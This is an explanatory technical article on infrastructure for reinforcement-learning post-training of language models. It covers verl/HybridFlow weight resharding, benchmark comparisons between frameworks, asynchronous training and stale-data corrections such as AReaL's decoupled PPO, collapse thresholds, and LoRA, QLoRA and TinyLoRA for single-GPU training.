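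HybridFlow, the basis of verl, changed how the program is organized. Earlier RLHF systems ran a separate program for each model, with a copy on every GPU that handled only that GPU's part of the work. This is fast, but each program also has to send its results to the right GPUs of the next model at the right time, so a new algorithm can require changes to every program. A single program that directs every operation on every GPU is easier to write, but a language model involves so many operations that sending the instructions takes too long.

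Sheng and colleagues used one central controller for the data flow and many controllers for the computation. The central controller only calls large operations, such as "generate responses" or "update the policy", and the GPUs coordinate among themselves within each call. Each operation has a rule for distributing its inputs and collecting its outputs, so the central controller can pass references while the data move directly between GPUs. A PPO loop written this way takes eight lines. Changing it to ReMax, which has no value model, requires adding one generation call and deleting the lines for the value model.

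HybridFlow's resharding engine also keeps one copy of the policy on one set of GPUs, but it moves fewer weights than the Hybrid Engine. Suppose GPUs 1 to 4 each hold a quarter of the model for training, and generation needs two copies of the model, each split into halves. The conventional grouping puts the first copy on GPUs 1 and 2 and the second copy on GPUs 3 and 4, with one half on each GPU. GPU 2 then needs the third and fourth quarters for generation, so it must store them in addition to the second quarter, which it trains. HybridFlow instead gives the first half of the model to both GPUs 1 and 2, and the second half to both GPUs 3 and 4. Each GPU already has one of the two quarters it needs and gets the other from the other GPU in its pair.

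With 14 GB of weights, each GPU receives 3.5 GB under HybridFlow's grouping and 10.5 GB under the conventional one. If a second group of four GPUs trains another copy, DeepSpeed-Chat gathers weights across all eight GPUs, and each receives 12.25 GB. In tests with 70-billion-parameter models, HybridFlow cut the transition time between training and generation by up to 78.2 seconds, or 89.1 percent.

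### How much faster is one framework than another?

The papers behind these systems report large speedups, each measured by the developers of the faster system.

| Measured by | Comparison | Models and hardware | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 2023 | DeepSpeed-Chat over Colossal-AI | OPT models, 8 A100 GPUs (40 GB) | 6 to 19 times |
| Yao and colleagues, 2023 | DeepSpeed-Chat over plain data parallelism with Hugging Face models | The same | 1.4 to 10.5 times |
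| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | OpenRLHF over a tuned DeepSpeed-Chat | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion, 16 or 32 A800 GPUs | 1.8 to 2.5 times |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2024 | HybridFlow over DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0 | Llama, 7 to 70 billion, up to 128 A100 GPUs (80 GB) | 3.7 times on average |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2024 | HybridFlow over OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | The same | 3.3 times on average |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2024 | HybridFlow over NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 | The same | 12.5 times on average |

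These figures are out of date, but their breakdowns are still useful. With a 70-billion-parameter model, OpenRLHF took 4,489 seconds to process 1,024 prompts and DeepSpeed-Chat took 10,407, with OpenRLHF faster in every stage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, OpenRLHF was faster at generation (263 seconds to DeepSpeed-Chat's 590) but slower at training (171 seconds to 126). OpenRLHF used only eight of its 16 GPUs for training, while DeepSpeed-Chat used all 16.

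The gap between HybridFlow and NeMo-Aligner is due more to the lack of a KV cache in the tested version of NeMo-Aligner than to the two designs. Without the cache, generation took up to 81.2 percent of that version's time. Shen and colleagues' measurements suggest that TensorRT-LLM would have closed much of the gap. Sheng and colleagues also forced every response to be 1,024 tokens long, so their results do not include the delays that uneven lengths cause in real runs.

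Independent measurements of verl and TRL are rare. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two on Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. On an internal task, verl processed 4,600 tokens per second per GPU and TRL 1,854. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 1,500 and 730. The paper attributes the difference to HybridFlow but does not test that explanation separately. verl's speed varied threefold between the two tasks, more than the difference between the libraries on either task, so tokens per second from different papers are hardly comparable.

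*RLHFSpec* (2025) presents a system built on verl that was up to 3.0 times as fast as OpenRLHF and up to 1.5 times as fast as verl. This suggests that verl was about twice as fast as OpenRLHF, though the two maximums may come from different runs. The paper attributes OpenRLHF's slower speed to its lack of parameter offloading (moving idle weights to CPU memory), which forced it to train on smaller portions of the batch. But Hu and colleagues' 2024 launch script did offload the reference and reward models, so the criticism probably concerns the other weights or a different configuration.

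NVIDIA compared two training backends, Megatron and PyTorch's FSDP2, within the same framework by running GRPO in NeMo RL 0.3. The choice of backend made little difference for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs, where a step took 112 seconds with Megatron and 122 with FSDP2. For a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, a step took 147 seconds with Megatron and 230 with FSDP2. Most of that gap came from training, which took 28 seconds with Megatron and 97 with FSDP2, while generation took almost the same time in both runs. The FSDP2 run had to use a less efficient batching method because of a memory fault, so part of the gap may be temporary.

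### One set of GPUs or two

The trainer and the rollout engine can take turns on the same GPUs (colocated placement) or run on separate ones (disaggregated placement). Colocation needs fewer GPUs, and new weights never have to cross a network. While one side runs, the other is idle and may move its data to CPU memory. With disaggregated placement, both sides stay loaded, and each can use the number and type of GPUs that suit it. One group of GPUs still always waits for the other in a synchronous step, so the main reason to use the extra GPUs is to overlap generation and training asynchronously.

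Sheng and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how to place models on GPUs, because they changed only the placement. When the four PPO models were the same size, putting them all on the same GPUs was fastest on clusters of 16 to 64 GPUs. At 96 and 128 GPUs, the 34-billion-parameter models ran faster in two groups, with the policy and reference models on one set of GPUs and the value and reward models on another. The 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs ran fastest when each had its own GPUs, with 64 for the policy, 32 for the value model and 16 each for the reference and reward models. Because the batch size stayed fixed, spreading a model over more GPUs eventually left each GPU with too little work to justify the added communication, so running models side by side used the hardware better.

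It is less clear how much time the weight transfer takes. Sheng and colleagues, citing OpenRLHF, say it takes up to 36.4 percent of an iteration when training and generation for a 70-billion-parameter policy run on different GPUs. In Hu and colleagues' own 70-billion-parameter test, it took 112 of 4,489 seconds, or 2.5 percent. That iteration lasted about 75 minutes, and the same transfer would be a larger share of a shorter one.

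Newer frameworks mostly let the user choose whether the trainer and generation engine share GPUs. LMSYS's *slime* (2025) lists both placements among slime's options, and NeMo RL 0.3 added separate GPUs for generation, at first only with the FSDP2 backend. Griggs and Moritz recommend separation for long tasks in which a few slow responses delay the rest. GRPO without a value or reward model also has fewer possible placements than PPO, whose four models can be grouped in 15 ways. With a single policy, the main decision is whether the trainer and engine share GPUs.

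### Ease of modification against scale

Faster layouts usually make the code harder to change. Griggs and Moritz rate FSDP as one of the simpler backends and Megatron as the fastest at large scale. Megatron uses its own model format, so a framework has to convert a Hugging Face model before training and convert the weights back for vLLM, as NVIDIA's *Adapting Megatron Bridge in Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* describes. A researcher with a new architecture may have to write that conversion first. TRL is one of the simpler frameworks. It runs the whole GRPO step in one synchronous function call, which a reader can follow from top to bottom.

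The larger frameworks are designed to hide this complexity. verl 0.7, from January 2026, confines five kinds of parallelism to a component called the model engine, so algorithm code does not have to handle them. NeMo RL, NVIDIA's successor to NeMo-Aligner, also has one main process that runs the training loop. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports a training run in which NeMo RL coordinated Megatron for training and vLLM for generation. But a central controller can become a bottleneck. Sheng and colleagues consider its overhead negligible because it issues only a few large calls. DistFlow, a framework covered in the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), removes the central controller so that training can scale further.

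Most of these controllers run on Ray, which places each component on suitable GPUs, passes large batches between processes through shared memory and restarts processes that crash. Open-instruct, for example, uses it to recover when a vLLM engine fails during a rollout. But a project that uses Ray also depends on its scheduler, data store and dashboard, and programmers may have to trace an error through processes on several machines.

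Hugging Face considers Ray worthwhile for runs that use 64 or more GPUs and last for days. PRIME-RL, PipelineRL and AReaL coordinate their processes mainly with ordinary Python tools, which are easier to debug when a team controls its whole cluster and rarely changes the layout. Griggs and Moritz favour Ray for its flexibility and scale, but their employer sells services built on it.

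## What is gained and lost when generation and training run at the same time?

In a synchronous step, the trainer waits until the last response is complete. With reasoning models, this wait can take up most of the step. Hugging Face calculates the generation time for a GRPO batch of 512 responses, eight for each of 64 prompts, with 32,000 tokens per response. On one H100, vLLM generates about 6,000 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model, so the batch takes about 45 minutes. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it generates about 1,200 tokens per second, and the batch takes about 3.7 hours. Eight GPUs would still need about 28 minutes for the larger model.

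Responses differ in length, and one slow response can hold up all the others in its batch. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents an asynchronous system built to avoid this delay. Its slides give the example of a batch in which most prompts take ten minutes and one takes two hours. The trainer gets nothing for two hours, and most of the generation GPUs are idle for 110 minutes of that time.

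Extra GPUs don't solve the problem, because a GPU generates efficiently only when it works on many responses at once. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) measured a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on an H100 and found that throughput rose almost linearly up to 128 simultaneous responses. Each GPU's throughput falls as the short responses finish and fewer remain, and spreading the batch over more GPUs also leaves fewer responses on each.

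### Separate GPUs with a buffer between them

An asynchronous framework puts generation and training on separate GPUs and runs both at the same time. The rollout engine places finished responses in a buffer. The trainer takes a batch from it, updates the policy and periodically sends the new weights to the engine. Between these transfers, the engine generates with older weights, so the trainer learns from slightly outdated responses. This policy lag, or staleness, is usually counted in training steps.

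The size of the buffer limits how far generation can run ahead. Hugging Face's March 2026 survey of 16 libraries found these designs, with TRL added for comparison:

| Batches in the buffer | Libraries |
|---|---|
| None (synchronous) | TRL, ART |
| One | verifiers-rl, OAT, Miles, slime (asynchronous mode) |
| Two or more, with a limit | verl, AReaL, NeMo RL, SkyRL, ROLL, PRIME-RL, open-instruct, torchforge, Tunix |
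| No fixed limit | PipelineRL, Atropos, slime (fully asynchronous mode) |

With one batch in the buffer, the engine generates the next batch while the trainer works on the current one. If generation takes 40 minutes and training 20, a step takes 40 minutes instead of 60, and the lag is at most one step. But the trainer still has to wait for the slowest response in each batch. A deeper buffer can avoid this, because the trainer can build a batch from whichever responses finish first.

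By the end of March 2026, Hugging Face had an early asynchronous design for TRL, in which a limited-size queue would label each token with the model version that produced it.

### Sending the new weights

Ten of the 16 libraries can broadcast the weights directly between GPUs with NCCL, which Hugging Face says takes roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters or more. verl groups the weights into larger packets and takes about 20 milliseconds. Atropos is among the slowest because it writes a checkpoint to disk and restarts the engine.

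Mixture-of-experts models make the transfer harder. The trainer has to send every expert, so the transfer grows with the model's total size, while the computation per token grows only with the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take about 1.3 terabytes in 16-bit precision. With expert parallelism, the trainer also has to gather the experts from their GPUs before each transfer, a step dense models do not need.

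The checkpoint-engine tool, which specializes in transferring weights, took 16 to 17 seconds to update Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, on 256 H20 GPUs. If generation continues during the transfer, the inference engine uses old weights for longer and the policy lag grows. Runs that train only a small adapter can send just the adapter and avoid most of this delay.

A library also has to decide what to do with responses that are unfinished when new weights arrive. The libraries in the survey handled them in different ways:

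| Treatment of unfinished responses | Libraries, March 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at once with the new weights | PipelineRL, open-instruct (optional) | One response mixes several policies |
| Stop, then resume from the saved tokens | SkyRL, slime, verl | The engine processes the saved text again, and the response mixes policies |
| Finish with the old weights first | AReaL, open-instruct (default) | The update waits for the longest response |
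| Cancel groups that are too old | PRIME-RL | Wasted generation |
| Change weights only between batches | verifiers-rl, OAT, Atropos, Tunix | Every update waits for a full batch |

Even the two libraries in the first row update weights differently. PipelineRL replaces all the weights between two tokens. Open-instruct sends one parameter tensor at a time, so a token may pass through some layers with new weights and others with old ones.

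### Three ways to handle stale data

NeMo RL and torchforge label each response with the version of the policy that generated it and drop responses that are too old. This is simple, but it wastes the computation used to generate them. A strict age limit can also remove hard problems more often than easy ones. In the training logs of another asynchronous system, *DORA* (2026) found that 58.9 percent of responses with no lag were correct, compared with 55.6 percent of those one version old. The difference disappeared when problems of equal difficulty were compared, so the older responses were no less accurate for their difficulty, but this does not measure how much the model learned from them. The older responses were also longer, with a median of 1,495 tokens against 1,015, because a long response is more likely to be unfinished when the weights change.

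A more selective rule can reduce the waste. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the engine generates a response from the lag added while the response waits in the buffer. Its method, PACE, discards more data when the buffer is fuller and uses an adjusted measure of staleness to choose which responses to drop. On mathematical reasoning tasks, PACE gave better validation results than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the time savings.

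SkyRL and Tunix limit how far generation can run ahead of training, so they don't need to check the age of each response. But if the limit is tight, the generation engine may have to wait for the trainer or for one very long response.

verl, slime, OAT and ROLL reweight the data using importance sampling. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the engine generated it and has 0.13 now, it counts 1.3 times. This keeps all the data but makes the gradient noisier. The weight for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each give a weight of about 21,000. Libraries therefore usually cap the weights, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias. The ratios may also include numerical discrepancy, which *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates from policy lag.

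The effective sample size shows how much of a batch still contributes after reweighting:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. With weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1, it falls to about 1.6 because one response dominates the update.

Many libraries combine these methods. In March 2026, PRIME-RL used all three, while AReaL and open-instruct limited the queue and offered reweighting as an option.

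### AReaL: a staleness limit and a modified PPO

AReaL limits staleness by controlling when generation can start. Let $N_r$ be the number of responses requested so far, including the new one, $B$ the training batch size, $i$ the current policy version and $\eta$ the maximum lag. The controller sends a request only if

$$\left\lfloor\frac{N_r-1}{B}\right\rfloor\le i+\eta$$

Suppose a batch has 512 responses, the policy has had ten updates and $\eta$ is 4. The controller can then request up to 7,680 responses in total. The trainer has already used 5,120 of them, so five batches can be in progress or waiting. With $\eta=0$, only one batch can be in progress or waiting, so training is synchronous.

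AReaL, as Fu and colleagues describe it, interrupts unfinished responses when new weights arrive. It discards the KV cache from the old weights, recomputes it with the new ones and continues the responses. Interrupting responses this way raised generation throughput by 12 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model. By March 2026, according to Hugging Face's survey, AReaL let responses finish instead. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a similar approach in which each generation worker completes its current minibatch before loading new weights. This avoids both recomputing the cache and mixing policies within a response.

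Standard PPO uses the old policy for two purposes. It corrects for the fact that another version wrote the response, and it sets the centre of the clipping range. With stale data, this holds the policy close to a version from several updates ago. AReaL uses decoupled PPO, an earlier idea of Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, which gives each purpose its own policy. It maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{behav}}}\min\left(u_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(u_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\right)\right],\qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}$$

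where each $\pi$ stands for the probability that the policy gives token $t$. The behaviour policy $\pi_{\mathrm{behav}}$ generated the token, and the proximal policy $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$ is the trainer's policy just before the current training step.

Suppose a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 at generation and has 0.14 when training on it begins. In standard PPO with $\varepsilon=0.2$, the ratio is 1.4, above the limit of 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. In decoupled PPO, $u_t$ starts at 1, so the token contributes with a weight of 1.4. Decoupled PPO needs an extra forward pass to compute the proximal probabilities.

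Fu and colleagues tested different staleness limits with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. AIME 2024 is a set of competition problems, and the scores are percentages.

| Maximum lag | Tokens per second | AIME 2024, standard PPO | AIME 2024, decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128,700 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 269,300 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 356,600 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 356,600 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
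| 8 | 371,700 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 382,400 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 396,800 | 34.0 | 36.9 |

A lag of two steps gave almost all the speedup. Decoupled PPO kept the score within about one point of the synchronous run up to a lag of eight, but did not make unlimited staleness safe. Standard PPO did worse at a lag of four than at eight or sixteen, which suggests that chance also affects when such runs go wrong.

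Fu and colleagues also compared complete training runs:

| Model and task | verl, hours | Synchronous AReaL, hours | AReaL, hours | Score, synchronous AReaL | Score, AReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, mathematics | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 42.0 | 42.2 |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| 14 billion, coding | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| 32 billion, coding | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

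AReaL's headline speedup of 2.77 times was measured on the 1.5-billion-parameter model against AReaL's synchronous version. Compared with verl, which was faster than that version, the speedup was 1.5 to 2.3 times and was smallest for the largest model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists results for other asynchronous systems ranging from 1.31 to 10.7 times, but these come from different models, hardware and measures of speed.

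### PipelineRL: new weights between tokens

ServiceNow's PipelineRL updates the model's weights while responses are still in progress. After every optimizer step, the trainer makes the new weights available. The generation engine checks for them between tokens, pauses briefly to load them and continues the same responses. The first tokens of a long response may therefore come from a much older policy than the last ones. In conventional training with several updates per round of generation, staleness instead rises from one batch to the next.

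PipelineRL keeps the old KV cache, which AReaL's interruption method discards, so new weights use attention data that older weights computed. Piché and colleagues tested the effect by replaying weight changes from saved checkpoints. The responses stayed close to what the newest policy would have written, and recomputing the cache brought them only slightly closer.

The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 17,000 mathematics problems, with 48 H100 GPUs for generation and 80 for training. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as conventional training with 32 updates per round. With 64, the conventional run diverged. However, Piché and colleagues simulated the conventional system in PipelineRL instead of running a separate one, and estimated its throughput on 128 GPUs from smaller measurements.

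Some tokens in PipelineRL were more than 50,000 samples old, or about 49 updates at the batch size of 1,024. Even so, the effective sample size stayed close to that of conventional training with eight updates per round. Maximum lag is therefore a poor measure of a batch's staleness when most of its tokens are recent. The speed advantage shrinks if responses all have the same length, or if a team has so few GPUs that each one already has plenty to generate.

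### When staleness causes collapse

In some asynchronous runs, the reward rises at first, then drops suddenly and does not recover. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and changed only the lag. The synchronous run was stable, but training collapsed at around step 220 with a lag of 8 updates, 150 with a lag of 16, and 130 with a lag of 32. *Stale but Stable* (2026) compared lags of 1 and 8 and also found a collapse at 8.

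Xu and colleagues noticed that successive gradients started to point in similar directions before the collapse, whereas in synchronous training they were almost unrelated. Stale data can make the trainer repeat a correction it has already made, so it overshoots. Their method, GAC, shrinks the part of a gradient that repeats the previous one and skips the update if the two are too similar.

The number of updates alone does not determine how far the policy has moved, because the learning rate sets the size of each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both in verl. They sent new weights to the engine every 8, 16 or 32 updates and used GRPO without any extra correction for staleness. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters:

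| Updates between weight transfers | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the transfer interval multiplied by the learning rate. All runs in the table with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less were stable, and all those at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. In a longer test, the 3-billion-parameter model was also stable at 2.56 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate to keep a run stable. Among the runs that collapsed, the learning rate alone determined when they did, so a lower rate can delay a collapse without preventing it, and a run that looks stable after 100 updates may still fail after 160.

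The exact pattern is somewhat uncertain because Song and colleagues could record a collapse only at a weight transfer, so the recorded times are multiples of the transfer interval, and they ran most settings only once. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, longer lags did make the collapse happen sooner. Under Song and colleagues' theory, this can happen in runs where the drift has not yet reached its full speed.

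The threshold does not carry over to other setups, so a team would need to find it again for its own. Piché and colleagues' conventional run learned normally with 16 updates per round and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which gives a product about six times the largest stable value in the Llama tests. That run had a different model and loss, and it used importance weights.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that the effective sample size fell before training collapsed, even with capped importance weights. Their method, VCPO, multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the current effective sample size divided by its on-policy value, so a fall to a quarter of that value halves the learning rate. VCPO also subtracts a baseline from the rewards, chosen to reduce gradient noise. It remained stable with data up to 128 steps old. On a long tool-use task with a lag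 of two steps, it matched the best synchronous accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105. With the same lag, a run that only capped the importance weights collapsed.

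## What can be trained on a single GPU, and who benefits?

Asynchronous training needs at least two groups of GPUs, but many people have only one GPU. Full training of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB of memory, and even an H100 has only 80 GB. Most single-GPU training therefore uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added matrices called an adapter. QLoRA also compresses the original weights.

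### LoRA and QLoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrix $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. The rank $r$ is usually between 1 and a few hundred, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the change. The adapter has $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ parameters per layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and its rank-16 adapter has 131,072 parameters, or 0.8 percent as many. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

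Only the adapter needs gradients and optimizer states. On Qwen2.5-7B, a rank-32 adapter has about 81 million parameters, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). At 16 bytes each, these parameters take 1.3 GB.

QLoRA stores each frozen weight in 4 bits. Its NF4 format has 16 possible values, chosen to suit normally distributed weights. Before each matrix multiplication, the software looks up the value that each 4-bit code represents. The adapter stays in higher precision.

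| Method, 7 billion parameters | Frozen weights | Trained parameters, gradients and Adam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | – | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 14 GB | 1.3 GB | 15.3 GB |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 3.5 GB | 1.3 GB | 4.8 GB |

These totals leave out activations and the KV cache, and a separate rollout engine on the same GPU may need its own copy of the weights. QLoRA also stores scaling factors for blocks of weights, which add a little to the 3.5 GB. Adapters are less necessary for very small models, since full training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes 24 GB by the same count.

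LoRA also saves about a third of the arithmetic in a training pass, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). For a matrix with $N$ rows and columns, full training takes $N^2$ multiplications per token to compute each of three things: the output, the gradient passed back to earlier layers, and the gradient of the weights. LoRA skips the weight gradient and adds only $6Nr$ multiplications for an adapter of rank $r$.

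Generation, usually the slowest part of online RL, gets no such saving. QLoRA even slows it down because the lookups take time. *QeRL* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA and three universities, puts the slowdown at 1.5 to 2 times.

### Why adapters suit preference training

With LoRA, the frozen weights can serve as the reference model that DPO and the KL penalty need. The software temporarily switches the adapter off to compute the reference log-probabilities, which saves the 14 GB that a second copy of the model would take. This works only if the frozen weights are the model that preference training starts from. If an earlier supervised stage trained its own adapter, the user has to merge that adapter into the weights first or keep it as a separate adapter.

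PPO can use adapters for both the policy and the value model. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that training then updates only a small fraction of each model's parameters, which makes PPO with 7-billion-parameter models more practical on one GPU.

Adapters also shrink the weight transfer to the rollout engine. Hugging Face estimates that a rank-32 adapter for a model of about 7 billion parameters is 50 MB and takes less than a millisecond to send, compared with 100 to 500 milliseconds for the full weights. The 81-million-parameter adapter for Qwen2.5-7B would be 162 MB in 16-bit precision, still about 1 percent of the model's size.

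Not all libraries take advantage of this. In March 2026, 13 of the 16 libraries in Hugging Face's survey at least partly supported RL with LoRA, and the survey's table lists ten of them as able to send the adapter alone. PipelineRL trained adapters but still broadcast all the weights. Of the other three, slime and torchforge had no LoRA support, and open-instruct offered it only for supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

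### The tools

Most of the popular single-GPU tools build on TRL, so they differ less in their algorithms than in convenience and efficiency.

- **TRL with PEFT** is the standard combination. PEFT is Hugging Face's library of adapter methods, and a user adds an adapter by passing its settings to an ordinary TRL trainer. TRL's documentation includes a guide, Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, to reproducing the Thinking Machines results.
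- **Unsloth** replaces parts of the model code underneath TRL's trainers with versions designed to need less time and memory.
- **Axolotl** lets users describe a run in a configuration file instead of writing a training script.
- **LLaMA-Factory** trains many kinds of models, including vision-language models, from a single script. In March 2026 PPO was its only online RL method, so it could not run GRPO.
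- **ART** trains agents and was designed around LoRA. By default it trains on one GPU and loads only the new adapter into vLLM.

The speed and memory figures that developers publish for their own tools are promotional claims until someone else reproduces them. The figures depend on the model, the response length and above all the baseline, since a tool looks much faster when compared with a badly configured alternative. Research papers can be unclear too. *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to reflect on their mistakes, gives LoRA's memory saving as 72 to 73 percent in one place and 66 percent in another.

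With Tinker, a hosted service from Thinking Machines Lab, the user writes the training loop, and the company's servers hold the model and do the heavy computation. According to Hugging Face, in March 2026 Tinker supported only LoRA and had no ready-made trainer for supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RL. Users built their own algorithms from basic operations, such as sampling text and computing gradients. Tinker lets users train models far too large for their own hardware, but they depend on one company's prices and choice of models.

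### Do adapters match full training?

The best-known evidence for adapters comes from Thinking Machines Lab, the company that sells Tinker. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and MATH using a simple policy-gradient method. LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training even at rank 1, with only 3 million trained parameters. A larger test with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave nearly identical learning curves for all LoRA ranks and for full training.

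Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information RL provides. If each response yields at most one bit, right or wrong, then 10,000 problems with 32 responses each provide at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in the rank-1 adapter. Supervised training can provide about one bit per token, so a large dataset can contain more information than an adapter can absorb. By this argument, an adapter has enough room for RL, but training may still not find the right values for its parameters.

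Other teams have found gaps. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, compared more than 12 adapter methods in TRL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics and on logic puzzles. *QeRL* includes tests with Qwen2.5 models. The scores are percentages:

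| Source | Model and task | Untrained | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 1.5 billion, average of six mathematics and science benchmarks | 40.5 | 44.9 | 42.5 |
| *QeRL* | 3 billion, GSM8K | 61.2 | 84.4 | 76.1 |
| *QeRL* | 7 billion, GSM8K | 76.3 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| Kazakov and Javat | 8 billion, hard mathematics | – | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Kazakov and Javat | 8 billion, logic puzzles | – | 19.1 | 11.8 |

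Tuning may explain part of the difference. Thinking Machines Lab tried a range of learning rates in every condition and found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full training, while Yin and colleagues used the same settings for all methods. But someone with a single GPU can rarely run a full search over learning rates, so the untuned results may be closer to what that person will get. Chance also matters. Kazakov and Javat measured an average of 73.2 percent over three runs of full training on the hard mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, and they ran the logic puzzles only once.

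The right rank is also disputed. Kazakov and Javat's LoRA runs scored between 73 and 79 percent at ranks from 1 to 64, but only 4.7 percent at rank 128. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such drop with the same base model, but it used different batch sizes and learning rates. The choice of layers may matter more than the rank. In Thinking Machines Lab's supervised tests, adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than equally large adapters on the feed-forward layers.

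Some variants of LoRA do better than the original. DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights separately, averaged 46.6 percent in Yin and colleagues' test, higher than full training. But PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the most important components of the original weights, collapsed to 0.2 percent.

Four-bit weights do not always reduce accuracy either. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, QLoRA scored 85.0 percent on GSM8K, 3.1 points below 16-bit LoRA. *QeRL* replaces QLoRA's NF4 format with NVFP4, a 4-bit format that recent NVIDIA GPUs can process faster, and encourages exploration by adding random noise that fades over the run. These changes raised the score to 90.8 percent, close to that of full training, and made it possible to run GRPO with a 32-billion-parameter model on one H100. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*,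 found that NF4 performed as well as 16-bit weights for a 32-billion-parameter model over four runs and five benchmarks.

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics with verifiable rewards. For training on human preferences, the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which PPO with LoRA matched or slightly beat full training on LLaMA-7B. However, a supervised study, *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), trained models to follow multi-step procedures in conversation and found that LoRA models had a lower loss on unseen conversations than fully trained ones but behaved worse. This weakens Thinking Machines Lab's supervised results, which are based only on loss.

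### Training with 13 parameters

In February 2026, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, showed how small an adapter can get. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix as follows:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\right)V^{\top}$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the main components of $W$ and stay frozen, as do the random matrices $P_i$. Training changes only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which all layers can share. With $u=13$, the whole adapter takes 26 bytes.

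GRPO with this adapter raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K, while supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached only 83 percent. However, another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a baseline from a different project, so much of the 15-point gain may come from learning the expected answer format. The results on harder problems are more convincing. With 196 parameters, the average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 53.2 percent, compared with 55.2 percent for full training.

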